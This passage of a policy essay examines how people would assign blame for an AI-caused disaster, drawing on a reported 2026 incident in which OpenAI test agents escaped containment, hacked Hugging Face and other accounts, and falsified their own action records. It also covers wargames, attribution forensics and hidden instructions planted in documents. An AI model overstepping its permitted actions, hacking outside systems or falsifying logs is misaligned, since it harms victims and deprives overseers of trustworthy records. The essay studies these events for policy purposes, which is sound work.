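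The culprit is the same in both accounts and the aim differs only slightly, since in both the agents were trying to cheat on a test. But OpenAI had written "all evidence" in a statement it described as preliminary, and the explanation changed five weeks later. After a deadly disaster, a correction of that size could give doubters a reason to question the whole account, much as each new clue from the FBI gave critics of the Sony attribution something to dispute.

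To judge the agents' aims, the investigators relied on text that the agents wrote while working, but this text may not reveal what produced the behavior. Some agents had also learned to falsify the records of their own actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

### How independent the investigation was

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. They said nothing important to their conclusions was missing, apart from the removals they pointed out. They had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". They also admitted they worried that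 a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stood by their findings.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that a company should not choose its own auditor or decide what the auditor sees. She also said the investigators had speculated from the agents' messages and reasoning without seeing the system logs. The transcripts also recorded the agents' actions, so the investigators had more evidence than she implied. But separate logs would have been a valuable check on agents that had tampered with their own records.

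Her point about scope is stronger. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident or the earlier incidents during training. The outside researchers could therefore establish what the agents had done in July but say little about whether OpenAI had been careless beforehand. The most detailed public account of that came from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the company published its own 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report.

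### Rogue agents or a careless company

Much of the early news coverage blamed the agents. Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, collected examples, including a report in *The Hill* that OpenAI's agents "went rogue" and an Associated Press reference to the *Terminator* films. Computer security specialists tended to blame the test. Dan Guido called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", and Jake Williams thought that talk of a model escaping amounted to an admission that OpenAI had built its test environment badly.

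OpenAI's August report supported much of this criticism. The company had missed or failed to act on several warnings that its models were breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The behavior had first appeared in May, and OpenAI concluded that alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developer intends, had failed as badly as security (CyberScoop's *OpenAI*). OpenAI argues in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that the guardrails on its public products would have recognized the activity as unsafe. The company presumably meant this to reassure customers, but it also means OpenAI already had a tool that could have caught the attack.

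Khlaaf and Klonick, a law professor, considered this negligence. Khlaaf objected to the word "rogue" because it attributes intentions to software and excuses the people who built it. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, thought the companies' message amounted to "it's not us to blame, it's the model". In *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, compared OpenAI to a chemical company announcing that an especially potent product had eaten through its container. He said the neighbors would not admire the chemical.

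These critics mostly disputed who was to blame. Khlaaf agreed that OpenAI had not set out to hack Hugging Face, and the investigators found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks. The agents therefore count as rogue AI in the sense used for the blackout, whether or not OpenAI was careless. The attack was also an accident, like the earlier example of a test on a supposedly sealed copy of the power network.

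Someone who shares Khlaaf's view might tell a pollster that a rogue AI did not cause the attack, and the pollster would count that person as a doubter. Delangue could be misread in a similar way. He said there was no malicious intent and blamed engineers' mistakes, but he did not doubt that the agents had acted autonomously. He compared them to a dishwasher, which people leave to run by itself even though it may leak or someone may put in the wrong product. He wanted companies to disclose records of what engineers had asked for and what the agents then did, so that people could tell a human error from an AI's.

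### The suspicion of a publicity stunt

Some people doubted that the event was real. Alderson writes in *The first known runaway AI agent* that most online commenters seemed to think the announcement was marketing. Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at the rival AI company Anthropic, received similar replies on the social network Bluesky and responded to them in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The suspicion had a basis, because AI companies do attract customers and investors by describing how powerful their models are.

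But the dates make the theory of a staged attack hard to believe. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced it publicly five days before OpenAI said anything. To stage the attack, OpenAI would have needed Hugging Face's help in deceiving the police, or would have had to commit a real crime and hope that Hugging Face forgave it. Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, separately confirmed that an OpenAI agent had hacked one of its customers (Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026)).

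Klonick made a more careful argument. She did not think OpenAI had planned the attack, but she thought it had described its failure in a way that advertised its models. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" that played down how serious the attack was. OpenAI had presented the announcement in its title as a partnership with Hugging Face, the victim, and offered Hugging Face special access to its models for defense. A company can exaggerate how capable its software is and understate its own carelessness when describing a real attack, and a reader who notices the exaggeration may wrongly conclude that the attack never happened.

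### Incidents at other companies

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three real organizations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The breaches dated back to April and happened during evaluations that someone had misconfigured. One model released a malicious program that ran on 15 outside systems. In both this case and OpenAI's, a model attacked a real organization during a test that should have kept it contained, but "misconfigured" suggests an accident, while much of the coverage of OpenAI had suggested a rogue AI. The explanation that reaches the public may depend heavily on the first word a company or a headline uses.

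Meta and Google had incidents involving Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models. When a developer hires a tester, each can blame the other for a mistake, even if both accept that the model did the damage. In another incident, an OpenAI agent opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Officials who find an unexplained foreign intruder in a government system have good reason to suspect spies first. If the developer did not come forward, this kind of accident could be mistaken for a foreign attack.

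Anthropic's November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an earlier case with an identified human attacker, a group Anthropic called GTG-1002. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which had tricked Claude into helping it attack about 30 organizations. It estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. In the terms used for the blackout, this was a foreign attack carried out with AI.

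Security researchers doubted parts of the story, Ars Technica reported in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Anthropic had not named the victims or published the technical traces that would let other defenders check its account. Some researchers also found it implausible that the attackers got such good work from a model that often makes mistakes. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. The doubts were mainly about how much the AI had done by itself. They resemble those about the Sony attack, where the accuser also kept its best evidence private. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, the victim published its own description before the developer spoke.

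### Inquiries and bills

Members of both parties responded to the Hugging Face attack. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called it "extremely alarming" and asked for mandatory independent testing. The day after OpenAI's announcement, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and to be able to shut their systems down. In September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

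The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. An official confirmed this to Reuters on September 30. But Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it.

It was less clear what the police would do. Hugging Face had reported an unknown attacker to law enforcement, and when OpenAI came forward, it was not known whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The FBI declined to comment. Gebru said she would have expected somebody to go to prison. Delangue told CBS that such attacks must remain illegal and that companies should answer for what their agents do.

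### Focus groups that had not heard the news

No national poll since July appears to have asked Americans what they think caused the Hugging Face attack. Some evidence comes from focus groups that Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, held on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women met in separate groups and turned a dial to register their reactions as they listened to a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reported that most participants in the August round had not heard of the attack, weeks after it made headlines.

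In the first round, the message said people should worry about catastrophic AI risks because the heads of AI companies, including Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Both conservatives and liberals then found catastrophic risk more plausible, and many were horrified. Several brought up films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though the new script had mentioned Hollywood and science fiction.

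One account persuaded people on both sides, which is encouraging. The conservatives' change of mind suggests that people may be persuaded more readily by an event than by a warning from an executive they don't trust. But the groups were small, and Engagious was looking for a message that would win support for AI regulation. It also rewrote other parts of the script between rounds, so the Hugging Face story may not be the only reason people changed their minds.

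More importantly, the participants were hearing a persuasive account of a model that escaped, hacked others and acted deceptively. Engagious wanted to know whether the story alarmed them, not whether they would still believe it after a politician called it a stunt or blamed China. Conservatives were already more worried than liberals about China, particularly about it gaining control of advanced chips. Most people were unaware of the attack, so they probably hadn't yet formed an opinion about its cause. A few weeks of argument between party leaders could have made the same groups respond very differently.

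### Why OpenAI's admission was persuasive

People usually find a confession more convincing than an accusation. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 20% chance that OpenAI's agents carried out an unexplained attack. She thinks there is a 50% chance OpenAI would admit it if they had, and only a 1% chance it would falsely claim responsibility if they hadn't. By Bayes' theorem, an admission should raise her estimate to 93%. If she instead puts the chance of a false claim at 10%, because she thinks AI companies enjoy this sort of publicity, her estimate should rise to only 56%.

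These figures would change after a disaster like the blackout, because a company facing lawsuits and perhaps criminal charges over hundreds of deaths would have much more reason to deny responsibility. If she expected the company to deny involvement 95% of the time when its agents were responsible and 99% of the time when they were not, a denial would lower her estimate only from 20% to 19%. She would have to rely on investigators, and her conclusion would depend on whether she trusted them.

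The harm at Hugging Face was limited, which made it easier for OpenAI to admit. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and credentials, and Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered anything its users download. OpenAI acknowledged that the agents had also got into four accounts on other services. Hugging Face publicly thanked OpenAI and joined its investigation, which the families of people who died in a blackout would be unlikely to do.

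The companies also combined their evidence quickly. Hugging Face knew which credentials the intruder had used, OpenAI had found the same ones, and a single exchange was enough to connect what each had seen of the attack. Even so, five days passed before the public learned who was responsible. In Madrid, the government needed only three days to commit itself to the wrong culprit before an election. After the blackout, the grid operator and the AI's developer might communicate only through lawyers.

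Neither party had much to gain by denying what OpenAI had said. As the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) pointed out, an American model had attacked an American company, which then defended itself with a Chinese model. That story is awkward for anyone who wants to blame China, and no election or public official was involved. Axios reported that in late July OpenAI was seeking federal approval to release its most powerful model to the public, though OpenAI said the prototype involved in the attack was never meant for release. But if a model the administration had approved caused a blackout, the president's opponents would have a reason to blame the model and his supporters would have a reason to blame something else.

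## What each explanation would lead people to demand

After the Hugging Face attack, people who agreed that OpenAI's agents were responsible still disagreed about what to do. Beliefs about the cause only partly determine what people demand, but they can matter a good deal. In a 2020 experiment, Toby Bolsen and colleagues found that what Americans believed about the origin of COVID-19 affected whether they wanted to penalize China. Each explanation of the imagined blackout would also support different policies, some of which conflict. If people blamed a foreign state, they might want their own country to build more powerful AI quickly, but many of the same people might want that work to stop if they blamed a rogue AI.

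### Deborah Stone's causal stories

In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that people treat a bad condition as a political problem only once they think human action caused it and could change it. Politicians and campaigners therefore compete to promote causal stories that suit them. A successful story makes somebody answerable for the harm and gives somebody else the authority to fix the problem.

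Stone sorted these stories by whether anyone acted on purpose and whether anyone intended the consequences.

| | Intended consequences | Unintended consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Purposeful action** | Intentional cause: someone knowingly does harm | Inadvertent cause: a deliberate act does harm that nobody wanted, through ignorance or carelessness |
| **Unguided action** | Mechanical cause: a machine, or a person acting like one, carries out somebody else's will | Accidental cause: nature, luck, or a machine that runs amok |

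*Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter on the theory, gives hurricanes as an example of an accidental cause. Its examples of intentional causes include cigarette makers that kept selling tobacco after they had evidence of the harm. Mechanical causes involve things that have "no will of their own" but that people have designed, programmed or trained to produce a result. The chapter also mentions Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018. A person sent the alert by mistake, but officials blamed a flaw in the alert system for the delay in correcting it, which moved part of the blame from their staff to a machine.

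Stone's table classes both human misuse and foreign attack as intentional causes, because the gang or the state meant to do harm, but the public would want to arrest a gang and retaliate against a state. An accident, in the sense used for the blackout, is usually an inadvertent cause in the table, because engineers install the faulty update on purpose but don't intend to cause a blackout. Stone's accidental causes are more like an ice storm, for which nobody is held responsible. A company facing lawsuits would want people to see its faulty update that way, so it would probably call the failure unforeseeable.

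Rogue AI is hard to place in the table. If people focus on the operator's decision to connect the agent to the substations, the blackout has an inadvertent cause, and they are likely to demand damages and stricter rules. If they see the agent as a machine that broke down, the cause is accidental and the obvious demand is for repairs. If the agent seems to have opened the breakers on purpose, to reach some goal of its own, the cause looks intentional even though no person intended the harm, and people would demand that somebody stop the agent and perhaps others like it. The mechanical category fits worst, despite its name, because the agent was not carrying out anybody's will.

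The theory describes political arguments better than it predicts laws. *Measles, Media and Memory* applied it to newspaper coverage of measles after a vaccine became available. Journalists first treated the disease as an accident of nature. They later blamed people who did not understand vaccination and officials who cut budgets, and then people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. Stone had associated inadvertent causes with liberals and intentional causes with conservatives, so by that standard the coverage was becoming more conservative. Vaccination policy moved the other way, with more federal involvement and wider powers to require vaccination.

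### Whom people blame when an AI chooses the method

People seem to treat an AI as something that can act on purpose. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts and people lose money. In one version, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking. In another, the user only asks it to make money, and the AI decides to hack. In the third, the AI also chooses the goal, reasoning that money would increase its influence. Just over 50 people read each version and rated the AI and the user from 0 to 100.

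| Who chose the hacking | AI as a cause | User as a cause | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The AI, to meet the user's goal | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The AI, to meet its own goal | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

The version in which the user orders the hacking is human misuse, and the other two are rogue AI. Most of the blame moved from the user to the AI when the AI chose the illegal method. Having the AI also choose its own goal did not significantly change how strongly people saw it as the cause. So after the blackout, the public might care a lot about whether somebody told the agent to open the breakers, and much less about whether the agent was seeking power.

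Carro and Lagnado also tested a version of the story that included the AI's developer. Participants judged the developer to be an important cause, and they held the user, but not the AI, less responsible than when the developer was left out. This is some evidence against Heidy Khlaaf's worry that calling an AI "rogue" excuses the people who built it, since participants blamed the AI without excusing its developer. But participants did not hear from a company trying to shift the blame, they were told exactly what everyone had done, and they were asked about causes and blame, not policy.

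However angry people are with an AI that they blame for harm, they still need a company or a person to pay for it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, treats the AI system and the company that deployed it as one party in its trials, alongside the victim and the user, and asks jurors about each party's contribution to the harm.

### If people blame a rogue AI

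The most urgent demand would be to switch off the agent and all its copies. People might then ask for limits on training new models, because whatever made this one misbehave could also affect its successors. They would also have a reason to want rival states to cooperate, since software can cross borders and no government would want an uncontrolled agent in its power grid.

This explanation would benefit groups that already wanted AI companies to slow down. It would also benefit the developer's competitors if the restrictions applied only to the developer's models, and the grid operator if it could shift the blame to the developer.

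If people wrongly blame the AI, the real culprit stays free. A foreign intruder who had framed the agent would still have the passwords, and engineers might have switched off AI tools that could have found the intruder. Hugging Face, for example, relied on an AI model to analyze the attack on its own systems. If governments cooperated on the investigation, a guilty government could also take part in it.

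The AI Kill Switch Act, which followed the Hugging Face attack, is good evidence that a rogue AI prompts demands for shutdowns. It is weaker evidence that people would demand limits on training, because being able to stop a model is very different from not building one. The conservatives and liberals in Engagious' focus groups found catastrophic AI risk more plausible after they heard about the attack, but this doesn't show that they wanted training to stop. A rogue AI could plausibly lead people to demand training limits, but nobody seems to have tested this after a real disaster.

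### If people blame criminals

If people attributed the disaster to human misuse, they would mainly demand the prosecution of those responsible. The experiment by Carro and Lagnado suggests that the public would strongly support this, since participants gave the user who ordered the hacking a blame score of 87.

The public might also ask how the criminals got such a capable tool, and demand that AI companies check who their customers are and watch for suspicious use. They might also want restrictions on open-weight models, because a developer can't cut off someone who has already downloaded a copy. Large companies that sell access to closed models would gain from both measures, since they can afford the checks and some of their competitors give models away. Police and prosecutors could expect more money and wider powers.

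None of this would have prevented a rogue AI from causing the blackout. The grid operator was a legitimate customer and would have passed any identity check. A false finding of misuse could also send an innocent person to prison, perhaps the employee whose password appears in the logs.

People who think criminals used AI can want either to keep it from criminals or to give defenders more of it, so it is particularly uncertain whether they would demand restrictions on open models. Hugging Face suspected early on that someone had misused a jailbroken or open-weight model, but David Sacks and Clément Delangue concluded that defenders needed models with fewer limits. User checks seem a more natural demand, but the link between blaming criminals and wanting those checks is also only plausible.

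### If people blame another country

If people blamed a foreign attack, they would demand retaliation, such as sanctions, a cyberattack or military force. They might also want tighter export controls to keep advanced chips and models away from the attacker, and faster AI development at home to keep the attacker from getting ahead. Defense contractors and domestic AI companies would benefit from this explanation. An administration that had neglected the grid would benefit too, because an attack by a hostile state would embarrass it less than a failure caused by a bad software update.

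Wrongly blaming a foreign country could be the most dangerous mistake of all. The Council on Foreign Relations has warned that the longer the United States takes to reduce the risks of ambiguity in cyberspace, the more likely unnecessary military conflict becomes. Even if the mistake did not lead to fighting, it could make a rogue AI more dangerous. If an American AI agent had escaped its developer's control and the public blamed China, the government might tell that developer to work faster and worry less about safety.

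Governments sometimes respond to foreign cyberattacks with sanctions, as the Biden administration did over SolarWinds. But people also use other events to argue for measures against a foreign rival. On July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise for members of two House committees. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how a bipartisan group played the United States during an imagined crisis over Taiwan in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. It attacked West Coast ports, then cargo-scheduling software, and kept moving toward whatever the American side had left undefended.

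People who already favor a policy can use almost any disaster to argue for it. CSIS presented the Hugging Face attack as a sign of the threat to come, alongside a speech by Xi Jinping about China's leadership in AI. It recommended better intelligence on how adversaries use AI, a lasting renewal of the law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the PILLAR Act, which would extend cybersecurity grants to states and cities through 2035. None of its recommendations would limit how American companies train or test their models, although an American company's test had gone wrong. The exercise was already about China, and CSIS did not claim that China had attacked Hugging Face, but its report used an incident that nobody blamed on a foreign state to support defenses against one.

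### If people call it an accident

If people thought the disaster was an accident, they would look for whoever was careless. The victims would want compensation from the developer, the grid operator or the supplier of a faulty update. Others would ask for outside audits and engineering standards, such as a rule that no single program may open breakers at dozens of substations without a person's approval. Auditors and lawyers would get more work. AI companies might also prefer this explanation to one that blames a rogue AI, since they could survive a fine and a new standard more easily than a limit on training.

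If someone had attacked the grid, a false finding of accident could give the attackers time to return while engineers were writing standards. It could also hide a rogue AI, because engineers might correct the setting that had let the agent reach the substations without asking why it opened the breakers.

People already sue AI companies without claiming that anybody wanted the harm. Carro and Lagnado mention two American teenagers who died by suicide in 2024 and 2025 after forming intense attachments to chatbots. Their families are suing the companies that made the chatbots. To win such a case, the plaintiffs normally have to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. After the blackout, the conduct of several parties could meet that test. The agent would not have opened the breakers if the developer had not built it, if the operator had not connected it, or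 if the regulator had forbidden the connection. A court would have to choose among them, and people's intuitions about blame would influence the choice.

Greg Casar's call for mandatory independent testing after the Hugging Face attack somewhat supports the link with audits. The Kill Switch Act combines a shutdown requirement with a duty to report safety incidents, which is a more typical response to an accident. This combination makes sense because the attack involved a rogue AI and was also an accident, and legislators don't have to settle on one explanation before they write a bill.

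### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, a public policy research organization, has watched officials and analysts respond to a simulated attack before and after they learned that an AI caused it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) describes four runs of the scenario, called Robot Insurgency, held over two months beginning in the spring of 2025.

Participants played the senior officials who advise the president in a national security crisis. At the start of the two-hour exercise, they learned that a massive cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. The scenario then jumped forward a week, and participants got confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading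 through computer systems around the world and taking over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate.

Participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected.

| Suspect | Response that participants favored | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
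| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents from spreading | Essential partner |

They thought these responses were mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation. A wrong guess about the cause could be disastrous. If the United States mobilized against China when a rogue AI was responsible, it would lose the partner it most needed. If it sought China's help against an AI that China had sent, it would give China time to move against Taiwan.

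Participants therefore wanted the government to be able to identify an attacker much faster, and to tell whether an AI had caused the harm by accident or on someone's orders. Uncertainty made them cautious in some respects, but not knowing whether more attacks were coming pushed them toward more aggressive responses and toward disruptive measures to prevent further harm.

After learning that a rogue AI was responsible, participants in all four runs wanted international cooperation, but they also worried strongly that China or another state might exploit the crisis, and they wanted ways to deter this. Some people in every run thought defending against AI would take more AI, and they wanted plans to develop it quickly. Smith and colleagues list plans to isolate or attack the agents, even with electromagnetic pulse weapons, but none to limit the training of new models. So the exercise supports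 the link between a rogue AI and cooperation with a rival, but it gives a reason to doubt that such a disaster would make officials want to slow AI development.

The four runs had 50 places, 17 filled by current or former government officials and 33 by analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Officials filled every place in one run, and analysts filled 11 of 12 in another. RAND invited most participants for their knowledge of AI policy or national security, so they were likely to think first about states and military options. Someone who had lost a relative in Los Angeles might care more about who would go to prison. Smith and colleagues identified common themes from notes and did not report votes, so their results can't show how many participants favored each response.

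The exercise also removed uncertainty about the cause, the problem that would matter most to the public. The organizers told participants that the AI agents were responsible, and participants had no reason to doubt it. A real president might get a low-confidence assessment, and a rival party might call it a cover-up. In two runs, participants discussed how the public might react but could not agree on what to tell people to do. Some thought the government might have to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

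### What officials did when they were less certain

CSIS also ran three wargames that varied how certain the government was about the culprit. The participants were experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks, and as in RAND's exercise, they played the president's senior advisers. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, by Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, reports the results, which CSIS published in September 2025. The last column counts how often participants used the word "kinetic", which in military language means physical force such as air strikes.

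| Suspect | Target | Deaths | Confidence in the attribution | Uses of "kinetic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Electrical grid, in winter | A few, indirectly | Very low | 2 |
| China | Water plant in Chicago | Some, with thousands poisoned | Low | 6 |
| Iran | Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | 20 |

Participants were hesitant about Russia and wanted immediate military strikes on Iran. But the dam attack also killed far more people, and Iran is a much weaker opponent than Russia or China. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that the games can't isolate the effect of certainty, and they want to run more games that change one thing at a time.

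The Russia game closely resembled the imagined blackout. Millions of people had no heat, and people online spread rumors blaming oil companies or environmental activists. One security firm accused the Russian government with high confidence, another blamed activist hackers, and the National Security Agency had not reached a conclusion. One participant was willing to "jump the gun" and accuse Russia publicly. Others asked how they could convince America's allies that force was justified without better evidence. Another participant worried that the public would blame the administration if the attackers had used a long-known weakness. This suggests that officials could have their own reasons to prefer one explanation.

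Participants in the China game seemed less troubled by low confidence about who was responsible. The water plant attack came while China was blockading Taiwan, so China's guilt seemed obvious to many of them, although one still urged the group to wait for better intelligence. If a rogue AI happened to cause harm during an international crisis, people could easily blame a rival country in the same way.

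Most participants in all three CSIS games said the attacker's intent did not matter. In the China game, the person playing the chief of staff argued that anyone who puts lye in drinking water knows that people will die. But RAND's participants wanted to know whether an attack was deliberate. The difference may come from the scenarios, since the CSIS games always featured a hostile state. Still, it suggests that if a Chinese company's AI agent escaped and blacked out an American city, American officials might decide that China should have known the risk and respond as if China had attacked on purpose.

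### Measures that do not depend on the cause

RAND's participants also looked for actions they would not regret, whoever turned out to be responsible. They suggested strengthening cyberdefenses for critical infrastructure and for military command and communications, isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Participants in every run also wanted backup systems for essential services. They also wanted a private channel for discussing rogue AI with China, which the two governments would have to set up before a crisis.

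These measures make sense under any explanation, but they have drawbacks, so "no regret" slightly overstates the case. Engineers who isolate a data center as a precaution may also cut off a hospital's records. Participants in every run were unsure whether the government could order a large shutdown, and in two runs they also raised security and civil rights concerns about requiring manufacturers to build shutdown switches into their products.

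Several of the defenses against China that CSIS recommended would work just as well against an AI acting on its own. They include backups that an intruder can't alter, procedures for running systems by hand, and tight limits on AI agents' permissions. With such limits, the agent in the blackout could not have opened breakers at dozens of substations, whether it had gone rogue, followed a thief's orders or received a faulty instruction.

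A government that took only the measures that make sense under all four explanations, such as backups, might look as if it were doing nothing, because few people campaign for such measures. A participant in the CSIS games thought Americans would want to see a physical response and would not notice a secret or digital one. This was an expert's guess about the public, but it fits the demand for punishment that often follows a disaster.

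In the table, "yes" means a measure would be sensible under any of the four explanations. No poll has tested whether the public would agree.

| Demand | Explanation that most supports it | Evidence for the link | Compatible with all four? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down the agent and similar systems for a long period | Rogue AI | The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to do it | No |
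| Limit the training of new models | Rogue AI | Plausible only | No |
| Cooperate closely with China during the crisis | Rogue AI | RAND exercise | No, it conflicts with retaliation |
| Prosecute the users | Human misuse | High blame scores in Carro and Lagnado's experiment | No |
| Check users' identities | Human misuse | Plausible only | No |
| Restrict open-weight models | Human misuse | Plausible, but some drew the opposite lesson from Hugging Face | No |
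| Retaliate | Foreign attack | RAND and CSIS exercises, sanctions over SolarWinds | No |
| Tighten export controls | Foreign attack | Plausible only | No |
| Develop AI faster at home | Foreign attack | Plausible, though some RAND participants wanted it for defense against a rogue AI | No |
| Make companies pay damages | Accident | Lawsuits over chatbots | No |
| Require audits of AI systems | Accident | Casar's call for independent testing | No, they would do little against an attack without AI |
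| Limit what AI agents can control | Accident or rogue AI | CSIS recommended it against China | **Yes** |
| Strengthen the defenses of power and water systems | Any | RAND exercise | **Yes** |
| Keep backups and manual controls | Any | RAND and CSIS exercises | **Yes** |
| Briefly isolate systems that may be compromised | Any | RAND exercise | **Yes**, if hospitals and other essential services can keep running |
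| Improve the government's ability to trace an attack | Any | RAND exercise | **Yes** |
| Set up a channel to China before any disaster | Rogue AI | RAND exercise | **Yes**, since it could also help prevent a mistaken war |

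## What evidence could show that an AI was the cause

In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, the organizers told officials that AI agents were responsible. Investigators of a real blackout like the one in the exercise would have to show that an AI system sent the commands, identify the model and whoever was running it, and find out what instructions it had. They would need to do this before asking whether the harm followed from those instructions, from an error, or from actions the system chose itself.

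A finding of rogue AI depends on all four steps. If investigators are 90% sure of each one, assuming the earlier ones are right, they can be only about 66% sure of the finding (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Someone who wants to reject the finding only needs to dispute the weakest step.

### Whether an AI sent the commands

The grid operator's logs look the same whether the commands came from the agent or from an intruder with the agent's password. Comparing records from different companies gives better evidence. Before an agent acts, the model behind it writes the command as text, often on the developer's servers. If those servers recorded at 2:13:58 that the model wrote an order to open a breaker, and the substation received that order two seconds later, a stolen password is a poor explanation. If the servers recorded nothing around that time, the agent may still be responsible, because it could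 have written a small program hours earlier that sent the commands at 2:14.

Some of these records may not survive. Companies delete logs to save money or protect customers' privacy, and a machine without power can't save new ones. Surviving records may also have been altered. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face case falsified records of their own actions, so investigators should rely most on copies that the agent could not reach. Even complete logs can leave the cause unclear. If commands reach dozens of substations within seconds, a person can't have typed them one by one, but an ordinary script can send commands just as fast as an AI.

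### Which model, and who was running it

The grid operator might have bought its agent from a contractor, which paid to use a developer's model and ran the agent on a cloud company's computers. Account records, bills and computing records can connect these companies, each of which may know only its own part. But an account record shows who paid for the agent, so if a thief used the account, the record would still show the customer's name.

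To test the model later, investigators need a saved copy of the exact version, along with its settings and the tools it could use. The model's name is not enough to identify that version, because developers often change a model without renaming the product, and some products switch between models during a task. The developer may have since replaced the version, or may refuse to hand over the model, which is probably its most valuable secret.

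### What the agent had been told

An AI agent gets its instructions from several places. The developer trains general rules into the model, the contractor adds standing orders, and the operator's staff assign particular jobs. The agent also reads emails, manuals and web pages, and an outsider can hide an instruction in any of them. If a foreign intelligence service planted an order in a maintenance manual, the operator's staff would see an agent black out a region for no apparent reason, and they might sincerely mistake a foreign attack for a rogue AI.

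Investigators need everything the agent read, not only the last request it received. That can be a huge amount of text if several agents were exchanging messages. Some of it may be gone, and a manager who gave a careless instruction has a reason to delete the record of it.

### Instruction, error or the system's own course

Suppose the records show that a manager asked the agent to test the breakers at one substation, and it opened the breakers at forty. A faulty database may have listed all forty substations under one name, which would make the blackout an accident. Or the agent may have understood the limit and exceeded it.

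The agent's written reasoning may not show which of these happened. Investigators can learn more by having the saved version repeat the job many times in a copy of the network, changing one thing at a time. If the agent opens all forty sets of breakers in 180 of 200 runs with the faulty database and in none with a corrected one, the database is the likely cause. If correcting the database makes no difference, the cause is probably the model or its instructions.

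A failure to reproduce the behavior proves much less. If the agent does something like this once in every 10,000 jobs, investigators who run 200 tests have a 98% chance of never seeing it. Yet an agent that handles 1,000 jobs a day would do it about once every ten days. A successful reproduction shows only that the agent could have caused the blackout on its own, and somebody may still have ordered this one.

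### When the instruction was vague

Investigators could have every record and still disagree about whether "the AI did it". Suppose the manager had told the agent to stop the overload alarms by morning, and it opened the breakers because a line that carries no current can't overload. The agent would have done what she asked, but in a way she would never have approved.

| What the manager asked for before the agent opened the breakers | Explanation that fits best |
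|---|---|
| Black out the region | Human misuse |
| Open the breakers on a list that somebody had compiled wrongly | Accident |
| Stop the overload alarms by morning | Disputed |
| Write a report about the alarms | Rogue AI |

The agent counts as rogue only if nobody directed or authorized what it did. The developer would argue that the operator authorized the agent to use the breakers by giving it control of them. The manager would reply that a competent engineer would know not to black out a city without being told. More logs would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what her request meant.

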